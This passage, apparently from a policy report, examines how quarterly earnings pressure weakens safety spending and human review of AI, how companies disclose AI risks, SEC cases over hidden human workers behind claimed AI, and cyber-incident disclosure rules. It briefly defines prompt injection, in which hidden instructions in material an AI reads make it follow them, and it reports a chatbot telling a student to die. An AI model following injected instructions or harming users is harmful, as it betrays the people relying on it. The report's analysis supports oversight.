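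*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models managers who can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on serving clients. Investors see the company's earnings but not whether managers have done this. They use current earnings to predict later ones, so higher earnings raise the share price. The managers care about today's price, perhaps because they fear a takeover or need to sell new shares.

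Suppose the insurer would earn $60 million a year after tax if it always checked its AI system's payments properly. Each year its managers skip $5 million worth of checks, and the resulting errors cost $8 million the following year. The insurer therefore reports $57 million a year ($60 million + $5 million − $8 million). Investors know that managers do this, so they add back $3 million and correctly conclude that the insurer would earn $60 million with proper checks.

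If the managers restore the checks, they must pay for them while still bearing the cost of last year's errors, so they report $52 million. Investors add back the usual $3 million and conclude that the business now earns only $55 million, which is $5 million less than before. If they expect half of that fall to last and value the company at 12 times earnings, its value drops by $30 million. The managers could explain what they did, but managers of a failing company might give the same explanation. The managers therefore keep skipping checks, and shareholders lose $3 million a year without getting a higher share price.

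Stein's managers keep shifting earnings forward until:

*next year's loss from the last dollar gained this year = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πα ÷ r)*

Here *r* is the return investors require, *π* is the share of their stock that managers expect to sell at today's price, and *α* is how much an extra dollar of earnings today raises investors' forecast of earnings in each later year. If *r* and *π* are both 10% and *α* is 0.5, managers will give up as much as $1.83 next year to report one more dollar now. Managers who ignored the share price would give up no more than $1.10. The limit is lower at start-ups, where current earnings are a poor guide to future earnings. If *α* is 0.1, for example, it falls to $1.34.

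In Stein's model, managers sacrifice future earnings even though share prices are right on average. A near-zero average return around AI layoffs therefore doesn't show that managers are protecting the long term. A rise in the share price when a company announces new investment wouldn't show it either, because if managers approve only projects with unusually high returns, each approval is unusually good news.

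In the model, disclosure can also help even if investors are not naive. Managers gain less by cutting spending that investors can see, such as the cost of a new factory. If the insurer reported its spending on checks separately, investors could tell a year of better checking from a year of worse business. But a separate figure may not be enough. After an accounting change in 1985, the chipmaker Analog Devices had to include in its own results the expenses of start-ups it had funded. It showed them on a separate line, yet its yearly investment in such companies fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. Stein presents the case as suggestive, and one company's investment can fall for many reasons.

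### Rewarding what is easy to count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies people who have several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. One example is a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure the contractor's attention to detail.

The contractor in the model will work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and care. The contractor will do both only if an extra hour pays the same in each. Nobody can measure care, so it can't earn a bonus, and even a small bonus for speed would lead the contractor to spend every hour on speed. If work done without any care is worthless, the owner therefore does best to pay a flat fee, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure.

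An insurer that pays adjusters for each claim they close can expect them to spend less time looking at each claim's photographs. The same reasoning applies to a chief executive whose bonus depends on earnings. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a company's choice between growth and profit margins as a similar problem, and study how that choice interacts with the way the stock market evaluates companies.

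The all-or-nothing result depends on strong assumptions. An adjuster who takes pride in careful work would probably not stop being careful for a small bonus. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude more generally that rewards for one duty should be weaker the harder it is to measure the other duties that compete for the same time. They suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The insurer could give checking to people without volume targets. It could also plant errors to make checking measurable.

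### What finance executives said they would do

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20 in depth. They asked what a company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss its earnings target. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Only 8% would change accounting assumptions. One executive explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but cannot easily challenge ordinary business decisions.

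Another question kept the investment the same and changed only the earnings target. Executives considered a project with a 16% return at a company whose cost of capital was 12%, so the project was worth doing. It would lower the current quarter's earnings by ten cents a share, and analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average stated chance of going ahead |
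|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The largest drop comes when the project would make the company miss a forecast it would otherwise meet. Executives gave a reason similar to Stein's model, saying that investors expect a healthy company to find the last cent or two needed to meet its forecast, so a small miss suggests hidden problems. Of the executives, 78% said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

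The survey's questions were hypothetical, and only about one in ten of the executives approached took part. It also grouped maintenance with research and advertising and did not cover safety, though maintenance can include safety equipment. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) describes the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. Investigators found that managers under pressure to cut costs had removed a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two years before the explosion. They concluded that the existing valve's failure contributed to the accident.

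### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for the effect of such pressure in injury records. They combined reports that workplaces submitted to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, with financial data on the companies that owned them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the data covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly workplace reports from 2002 to 2011.

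Nobody can observe earnings pressure directly, so Caskey and Ozel inferred it from companies' results. Companies that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents were the most likely to have pushed hard to reach it. The median workplace at these companies had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at companies that missed the forecast or beat it by more than two cents. The gap was roughly 12% after allowing for other differences, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog.

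At companies that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where employees produced more and where discretionary spending was unusually low, which suggests that heavier workloads and cuts to safety spending both played a part. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel could not confirm that these companies had cut it. Strong demand could also produce both harder work and earnings close to the forecast. Still, the link between just meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at companies that depended on government contracts, which a poor safety record can disqualify from bidding. Pressure to meet forecasts seems to do less damage where unions defend safety or injuries cost the company more. That fits the argument for liability at least as well as the argument for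 disclosure.

Later research extended the method to other harms. UCLA Anderson Review reports that companies that just met or beat forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to commit wage theft, such as denying overtime pay. Another study found that US companies released 15% more toxic substances when they were close to the forecast than when they were far from it. Injury rates were 10% higher at companies under pressure from short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Short sellers may expose careless companies, as opponents of new rules hope, but they may also make managers more anxious about the next quarter.

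### Analysts who also watch for accidents

Besides setting earnings targets, analysts question managers and visit sites, and an accident can lower the profits they are trying to predict. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, used much the same injury data to compare companies with many and few analysts. An increase in coverage from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with 1.27 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers, or 16.4% of the average injury rate. However, the smallest estimated effect was less than a quarter of the largest across different versions of the analysis.

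Because safer companies might attract more analysts, Bradley and colleagues examined eight closures and eight mergers of brokerage firms, which ended some analysts' coverage for reasons unrelated to the companies they followed. Injury rates at the affected workplaces rose by 33.2% relative to similar workplaces. The finding that injuries rose is more credible than the size of the increase, because a company would usually lose only one analyst in a closure or merger, yet the estimated effect is twice that for the much wider gap in coverage.

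Companies covered by more analysts were also more likely to tie executives' pay to safety and to discuss safety on earnings calls. This supports the view that markets can restrain carelessness. But Bradley and colleagues also confirmed that injuries were higher at companies that just met forecasts, so analysts' forecasts can make a workplace more dangerous even when their questions make it safer.

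### Injuries after a change of owner

If the stock market causes the pressure, workplaces should become safer when a company leaves it. Cohn and colleagues studied private-equity buyouts, in which an investment firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. The buyouts took US companies off the stock market between 1997 and 2007, and the study matched 244 of these companies to 13,452 workplaces. It compared injuries in the four years before and after each buyout with injuries at workplaces of similar size in the same industry. Relative to those workplaces, injuries per employee fell by 11.1 to 15.0%. Inspectors also found fewer violations, so worse record-keeping probably does not explain the whole fall.

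Employment at the acquired workplaces fell by about 13% over the same period. The cuts were larger at workplaces with few injuries, which suggests that the new owners mainly dismissed office staff. For example, an executive at the retailer Garden Ridge Pottery said the company had cut its administrative staff from 350 to 60. Companies can therefore cut many jobs and still become safer. An insurer could similarly cut jobs by closing its call center while keeping its adjusters.

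Relief from quarterly targets may explain part of the fall in injuries after buyouts. A former private-equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that owners sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years, and said "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Injuries also fell more at companies that many analysts had followed before the buyout. But executives also described closer monitoring and better data after buyouts, and Cohn and colleagues call any conclusion about short-term pressure speculative. A buyout may replace analysts' targets and scrutiny with an owner who watches the company more closely than any analyst did.

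Coal mines are a closer parallel to rare AI failures. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) followed US mines as they passed between private and publicly traded owners. When a mine passed to a publicly traded owner, safety violations that inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, but there was no sign of an increase in the most dangerous violations. Coal output per hour rose by 13.2%. Deaths increased fourfold relative to the sample average, but this estimate is probably imprecise because deaths are rare.

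The managers apparently took risks that would seldom show up in any one year and that investors find hardest to detect. These effects appeared only in years of falling coal prices, when managers had most reason to fear for their jobs. However, they also appeared only at mines near the owner's headquarters. Private owners may have spent more on safety because they knew the miners, so the difference may come partly from local ties rather than the stock market. When inspectors' offices moved farther from a mine, violations rose at publicly owned mines but not at private ones.

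### From injuries to AI errors

These studies make it plausible that earnings pressure weakens human oversight of AI. Companies report reviewers' wages, like safety spending, only as part of larger totals in their accounts. The injury rate was only 12% higher, which suggests that companies reduced safeguards rather than abandoning them.

The effect on AI oversight may differ in size. Employers that OSHA covers must generally log work injuries that need more than first aid, and inspectors can read the logs. Most companies have no similar duty to count their AI systems' errors. An injured worker also knows about the injury, while a customer whose claim an AI system wrongly refuses may never learn of the error. Several restraints on workplace danger, including insurance premiums and the vetting of government contractors, depend on injury records. Without such records for AI errors, pressure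 to meet earnings targets could damage oversight more than it damages workplace safety.

There are also reasons to expect less damage. More injuries are plainly bad, but a company may employ fewer reviewers because its AI system needs less checking. Caskey and Ozel, like Bradley and colleagues, also left financial companies out of their sample, so neither study's results cover insurers, whose supervisors may notice if claims handling gets worse.

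Earnings pressure probably affects oversight mostly through changes that companies don't announce. Dismissing reviewers can bring severance costs in the same quarter that a manager is trying to meet an earnings target. Leaving vacancies unfilled, auditing fewer claims or raising each adjuster's quota saves money without that cost. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 90% of technology executives said they would cut discretionary spending to meet a target, compared with 79% of executives in other industries, so technology companies may be especially likely to make such cuts.

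An insurance regulator with access to approval logs could repeat Caskey and Ozel's comparison for AI oversight. It would check whether adjusters spend less time on each claim, and catch fewer planted errors, in quarters when their company just meets its forecast.

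## What companies tell investors about automation and human review

A regulator may be able to inspect an insurer's approval logs, but shareholders usually have to rely on what the company publishes. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University searched more than 30,000 annual reports on Form 10-K for AI-related terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The reports came from more than 7,000 US companies and covered 2020 to 2024. The search found about 110,000 matches. The researchers checked 385 of them by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI.

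The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the increase coming after 2022. But companies wrote an average of only 2.7 sentences about AI risk for 2024, while the risk sections of the largest US companies run to about 13 pages. Of all companies, 26% mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also closely read the AI passages of 50 companies: the ten largest US technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk but did not describe it as part of their business. The most common risks were legal and competitive, such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act or the danger of falling behind rivals. Much of the wording was generic. Meta, for example, warned that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance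 our products". The researchers did not measure how much of the text was boilerplate, so this finding rests on their reading of a small sample. Large technology companies often blamed possible harm from AI on other people's misuse and rarely acknowledged their own part in it.

Two companies in the sample came closer to discussing verification. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, warned that neither its sponsor nor the companies it owns can fully check how AI systems turn inputs into outputs. Cognizant, an IT services company, told investors that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias takes significant investment and could reduce its profit margins. Investors could not learn from this warning how many errors the testing prevents.

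### Later counts, and what they leave out

Studies from 2026 confirm that companies mention AI risk more often but still give little detail. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports had mainly substantive passages about AI risk, which described how the harm could arise and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Each report received the rating that most of its passages received, so some other reports may contain one substantive passage among several vague ones. Just seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed harm that AI had already caused.

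*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond annual reports to other public documents, such as AI policies. It found that 32% of the world's 100 largest listed companies acknowledged none of 24 types of AI risk, and it estimates that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62%. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher rate of disclosure, with 72% of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. But the S&P 500 covers only large US companies, and the two counts probably define risk differently. For example, a company that warned only about the cost of AI regulation would be naming a material risk, but not necessarily one of the 24 types, which mostly describe harm that AI can cause.

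There is much less data on what companies say about autonomous agents. Bloomberg Law's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* reports that the number of S&P 500 companies using AI terms in their annual reports rose from 55 in 2019 to 444 in 2024. "Autonomous systems" was one of the terms, but the total combines it with nine others. Jaworski and Sutton also used their software to identify companies using AI agents that work without continuous human oversight, but they left the results out of their analysis because they had not tested how accurately it recognized passages about such use.

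The Conference Board, a business research group, found six S&P 500 companies in 2025 that raised unsettled legal questions about AI in their risk disclosures. These questions include who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm and how courts will treat copyright and similar claims over training data, so fewer than six companies may have mentioned autonomous systems.

None of these counts measures how many companies tell investors whether people review what their AI systems do. Researchers sorted the statements by AI term or by type of risk, so a general warning about AI errors would count as disclosure whether or not anyone checked the output. A better count would record whether a company says who approves its AI systems' actions, what share of those actions they approve, and whether either has changed since the previous year.

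### AI incidents and the filings around them

Even a brief warning could help investors if it identified the kind of failure that later occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by comparing AI incidents with the SEC filings of the companies involved. They took the incidents from three public databases and used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' risk factors into 24 types. They had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

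In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk before or after the event.

Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. Companies disclosed the relevant type for 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation. This fits the view that disclosure to investors leaves out losses that other people bear. But Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe what each incident cost the company, so some of the undisclosed risks may have been material, and the company should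 have disclosed them.

The share of incidents of a type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But this measure is lenient, because it counts a single sentence about inaccurate AI output as a warning of every later inaccuracy. Much of the apparent foresight also comes from long lists of risks, which match many incidents by chance. When the researchers randomly swapped the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, earlier warnings still matched 54% of system failures, compared with 62% in the real data.

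Companies that had only deployed the AI system involved in an incident had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that had provided the system. If the hypothetical insurer bought its claims system from a supplier, its investors might learn more about the system's weaknesses from the supplier's annual report than from the insurer's own.

Companies also rarely told investors when something had gone wrong. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves (1.7%). Where a company had already disclosed the type of risk, it left the warning unchanged after 45% of incidents, and after another 44% it changed the wording without adding anything about that risk. Tesla was more specific after a fatal crash, naming its Full Self-Driving feature in a July 2022 filing. Most companies that stayed silent probably broke no rule. One misleading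 image in Google's search results, for example, is unlikely to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. But investors could not use these filings to compare error rates across companies.

General warnings may still have some value. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. This may be because investors had already allowed for the risk, but companies that disclose more may also differ in other ways, such as having less serious incidents.

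### Presto's drive-through orders

Some companies publish figures on how often people step in. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes a misleading figure published by Presto, which sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the system eliminated human order taking. In January 2023, it also told investors that the system had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%.

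Those rates counted only restaurant staff. In the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned a customer's speech into text, and a remote worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order. The system could not process any order without this help. Presto began testing a more advanced version in June 2023, but remote workers still had to enter about 70% of its orders. Even counting only restaurant staff, the average rate for restaurants using Presto's own technology was 85%, the company disclosed that December.

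According to the SEC, several executives had worried about Presto's wording. One complained in January 2023 that the company was advertising accuracy above 95% without telling investors that "AI is doing NONE of the work". An analyst who covered the shares did not know how much people were involved until Presto disclosed it in November 2023, and would have considered this material when rating the stock. By then, Presto had raised about $65 million in private offerings in September 2022 and May 2023.

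Presto corrected its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. The SEC found that nobody at the company was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC ordered it not to break the rules again. The D&O Diary notes that there was no civil penalty; the SEC had taken Presto's poor finances into account. The Diary also cites a commentator who believed this was the first case over AI-washing (misleading claims about AI) against a company that files reports with the SEC.

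Presto's corrected filings show that a company can report its automation level in some detail. By the end of 2023, investors could read that people had to step in on every order at most locations using Presto's own system, and on about 70% of orders at the few locations testing the newer version. To make such figures comparable between companies, a disclosure rule would have to specify whose interventions count. If it left out contractors or workers abroad, a company could improve its reported rate by shifting the work to them.

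### Nate's shopping app

As a private startup, Nate did not publish annual reports, so its investors had to ask their own questions. The company promised that its app would complete purchases on any shopping website with one tap. In a civil complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed the purchases.

According to the SEC's complaint, an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger in February 2020 for the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for the company's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. The fund invested $4 million about five weeks later.

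Saniger also allegedly kept engineers ready during demonstrations to complete investors' test purchases by hand. In June 2021, the month Nate finished raising another $34 million, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares that month.

Prosecutors have brought criminal charges over the same conduct. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Nate used hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines. It says Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees the data was a trade secret. The deception allegedly began to come to light in June 2022, when the news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed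 in January 2023, and its investors lost almost all of their investment.

Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025). Both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026, according to *The First Real Test* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and the court had scheduled a status conference for November 5. The firm calls this the first case about AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of settlement, so a verdict could clarify how much exaggeration the law allows.

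### What hidden workers reveal about investors

If the allegations are true, Saniger believed that investors would pay more for a company that needed fewer people. At least one investor asked about this before buying shares. Presto's emphasis on its "non-intervention" rate suggests that it believed the same.

A hypothetical company shows why the figure matters so much. It brings in $10 million a year in revenue by charging $1 for each restaurant order its system takes. Computing costs 20 cents an order, and labor costs 40 cents for each order a remote worker enters. Investors value the company at ten times gross profit.

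| Orders that workers enter | Gross margin | Company value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | $40m |
| 70% | 52% | $52m |
| 5% | 78% | $78m |

An investor who believes that workers enter 5% of orders, when they enter all of them, would pay almost twice what the company is worth by this measure. Real investors would probably care even more, because a company that needs few workers can grow without hiring thousands more.

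The two cases do not show how much more investors paid. Nobody can know whether the venture fund would have invested in Nate if Saniger had given the true rate, or how much it would have offered. Nate's failure to raise money after the news report does not measure the difference either, because investors may have been avoiding a founder they no longer trusted as well as a product that depended on call center workers.

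They also do not show how common such deception is. Quinn Emanuel's survey of AI cases covers only a few others, and most of these involved no hidden workforce and were about whether the AI did what the company claimed. In 2024, for example, the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming AI capabilities they did not have. Enforcement cases include only companies that get caught. Nate started using simple bots for some purchases in late 2021, and if the bots had soon handled nearly all purchases, its earlier claims might never have been discovered. On the other hand, many startups may describe their human workers honestly, and the SEC has no reason to bring cases about them.

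The hidden workers in these cases were also mostly doing the job themselves rather than overseeing an AI system that did it. Investors who prefer a company without them may want lower labor costs and technology that works, not an unreliable system running unchecked.

The opposite deception, in which a company claims to have reviewers it has dismissed, would be more worrying for human oversight. Presto had at least published a specific figure that it could correct. An insurer that has published no figure could dismiss its reviewers without contradicting itself.

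The Nate case also weakens the argument that investors can get the information they need by asking. The venture fund asked a good question and used the app, but allegedly still received a false answer. An investor with more access could have asked to see the automation dashboard or a random sample of order logs. Someone buying a few shares in a public company cannot do that, and would depend on the company to publish the figure and on an auditor or regulator to check it.

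### What AI developers tell investors

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems could tell investors a lot about how agents fail, but some of them are private. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A company must file a registration statement before it sells shares to the public. MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026) noted that the draft's account of investment risks would remain confidential for now.

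In September, Semafor's columnist wrote in *How do you price the end of the world?* that he was still looking forward to seeing how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would handle the risk factors in their offering documents. His satirical version said the company could not guarantee that its products would not cause civilization to collapse. At that point, investors could not learn about agents, incidents or human review from either company's offering documents.

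Developers that are already public publish risk factors. Allmendinger and colleagues quote Meta's January 2026 annual report, in which the company warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, so that the system follows them. Allmendinger and colleagues criticize Meta for adding agents to its list of possible risks without acknowledging that this risk had already materialized.

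Saeri and colleagues found a similar gap in the public documents of companies that develop general-purpose AI. Of these companies, 85% acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment is the risk most closely tied to human oversight of agents, because a person may need to stop a system that is effectively pursuing the wrong goal.

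The largest gap is among companies that do not report to the SEC. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents, about three-quarters of which involved no company registered with the SEC. They linked OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, the SEC's general disclosure rules will apply to them, but those rules do not specifically cover AI incidents or intervention rates.

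## What cyber-incident disclosure rules achieved in the United States

The closest US precedent for a rule on AI incidents is the SEC's rule on cyberattacks. The SEC relied on its general disclosure rules for more than a decade, then in 2023 adopted a rule requiring companies to report serious attacks within days. Researchers have since studied how companies and investors responded, and banking groups have asked the SEC to repeal the rule.

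### Guidance without a deadline

In 2011 SEC staff acknowledged that no disclosure requirement mentioned cyberattacks, but said several could still oblige a company to report them, including those on its business, risk factors and management's discussion of results. Atkins now makes much the same argument about AI. In 2018 the commissioners issued their own guidance, which also advised companies to consider stopping insiders from trading between an attack and its disclosure. Neither document set a deadline for reporting an attack. The SEC (2023) concluded that companies were still disclosing too little.

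In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne summarize their evidence for that from attacks between 2010 and 2015. They compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with those they kept quiet until outsiders, such as customers or the hackers, revealed them.

| Average fall in the company's value | Company disclosed the attack | Outsiders revealed it |
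|---|---|---|
| Over three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

For a company worth $10 billion, the monthly falls come to $72 million for disclosed attacks and $356 million for hidden ones. Amir, Levi and Livne treat the fall in value as a measure of the damage and conclude that companies hid the worse attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment. But the hidden attacks also looked more severe by the companies' own damage estimates and by an index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach.

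One study estimates that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is at least a 40% chance that one has happened. Companies that stayed silent had fewer analysts following them, weaker governance and a lower risk of lawsuits. Existing rules already required companies to disclose material attacks, so these findings are evidence against the view that those rules are enough. They do not prove that any particular company broke the law, and nobody can count the attacks that never came to light.

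The larger fall after exposure may not deter concealment either. Even if the whole difference between 0.72% and 3.56% were a penalty for hiding an attack, hiding it would cost shareholders less on average than disclosing it whenever the chance of exposure was below about 20%.

A clearer duty to disclose can change what managers do. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of a cyberattack before disclosing it when state law clearly required them to report it. When reporting depended more on their own judgment, they tended to trade on the news they were withholding.

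### How the 2023 rule works

Suppose hackers copy customer records from the hypothetical insurer, and its staff discover this on Monday, March 2. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the insurer then has to take these steps:

1. It decides "without unreasonable delay" whether the incident is material. The rule sets no number of days for this decision.
2. If it decides on Tuesday, March 10 that the incident is material, it has four business days to file. Its report is due on Monday, March 16, two weeks after the discovery.
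3. In the report, it describes the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company.
4. If it does not yet know some of this, it files an amendment later.

A company may wait longer to disclose an incident if the US Attorney General determines that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. AT&T learned on April 19, 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs, and it reported the theft on July 12, according to the filing reproduced in Haapamäki and Sihvonen's *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*. The Justice Department had twice approved a delay.

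The SEC narrowed the rule after receiving more than 150 comment letters. Its 2022 proposal would have required companies to say whether they had fixed the problem. Some commenters warned that this disclosure would help attackers, and the final rule leaves it out.

The rule also added Item 106 to Regulation S-K. It requires a company to describe in its annual report its processes, if any, for managing material cybersecurity risks, and to say whether such risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. The company must also describe the board's oversight of these risks and management's role in handling them. It does not have to disclose its security spending, the number of attacks or the time it took to detect them. Item 106 therefore resembles the Investor Advisory Committee's proposal for AI, under which investors would learn who is responsible but not how well the safeguards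 work.

### The shift to voluntary reports

Companies at first reported more than the rule required. *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2024) covers the first 11 companies to file, up to late March 2024. They filed an average of 5.45 business days after detecting the incident, and eight filed within four business days, although the deadline runs only from when a company decides the incident is material. Nine of the 11 identified no material impact, even though they were filing mandatory reports meant to tell investors about material incidents.

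On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, said companies should use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. For other incidents, including those they were still assessing, he suggested Item 8.01, the voluntary "Other Events" item.

Many companies followed this advice. Debevoise (2025), a law firm that tracks the filings, counted 26 companies that had used Item 1.05 by February 2025, and *Cyber Disclosure* (2025) reports that 28 had used Item 8.01 since Gerding's statement. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), which counts from April 2024, gives totals of 15 under Item 1.05 and 26 under Item 8.01. By May 2026, Debevoise's figures had reached 29 for Item 1.05 and 50 for Item 8.01, with five companies counted under both, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

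That makes 74 companies in almost two and a half years, or about 1% of US public companies. The exact totals are uncertain. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Maxwell Block, 2025) counted 36 companies under Item 1.05 by November 2025, more than Debevoise counted six months later. The two counts probably include different filings.

The voluntary reports may be useful early warnings. They also let a company tell investors about an attack without formally deciding whether it is material, and few of these companies later filed under Item 1.05. ComplianceHub.Wiki points out that an early voluntary report makes it harder for the SEC to accuse a company of delaying disclosure of a material incident. Some companies may therefore file these reports only because of the mandatory deadline.

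Investors usually cannot tell whether a company met that deadline. The data vendor edgar.tools examined 71 filings and found that only 12 gave the date the company decided the incident was material. Nine of those 12 were on time.

### Faster news, but little reaction to annual descriptions

The best evidence that the rule helped investors comes from Mallory Bell's University of Washington doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026). It found that companies became more likely to report breaches on Form 8-K after the rule, and so disclosed them far sooner after discovery. Share prices reacted more strongly to these reports than to other kinds of breach disclosure, even after controlling for severity. The first reports also became shorter and less specific, and companies followed them up more often, so investors may have to wait for the details.

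Maxwell Block measured the price reaction to 54 filings under Item 1.05. From the day before the filing to five trading days after it, the shares fell by 3.07% on average, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. These returns are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. The study also counts repeat filings by the same company as separate incidents, though some may be updates on a single attack. Still, the difference between small and large companies fits the earlier point that the same harm matters less to a larger company's shareholders.

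Investors seem to have made little use of the annual descriptions. Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied 3,440 companies' first reports under Item 106. The median company kept its existing warnings about cyberattacks and added 29 sentences, mostly about its processes, board and managers. On average, about 59% of the text was redundant when measured against a compressed summary. Companies that had suffered attacks did not write longer or more specific descriptions than other companies.

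Among 1,204 of these annual reports, longer or more specific descriptions were not associated with larger share-price moves around the filing date, and analysts hardly responded to them either. Every company had to publish a description, so this test compares detailed descriptions with vague ones and cannot show how investors would fare without any. Investors may also have learned the important facts earlier from other filings. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a paragraph about a board's AI committee would make investors reward companies less for removing human reviewers.

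None of these studies shows that the 2023 rule made companies spend more on security. Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity* reports that experts interviewed for Haapamäki and Sihvonen's study thought the main benefit was internal, because companies had to document who was responsible for what. Mandatory disclosure also made the risks more visible to senior managers. Both effects could improve security, but a company can document its responsibilities without hiring anyone.

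Investors may respond more to disclosures about spending. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* used SEC comment letters, in which the agency questions a company about its filings, to study the effect of disclosing security investments. Companies that disclosed these investments could raise both debt and equity more cheaply. This fits Stein's model, in which managers gain less from cutting spending that investors can see. For AI, the equivalent would be disclosing how much a company spends on checking its systems' decisions, though that figure would not show whether the checks work.

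### The end of the SolarWinds case

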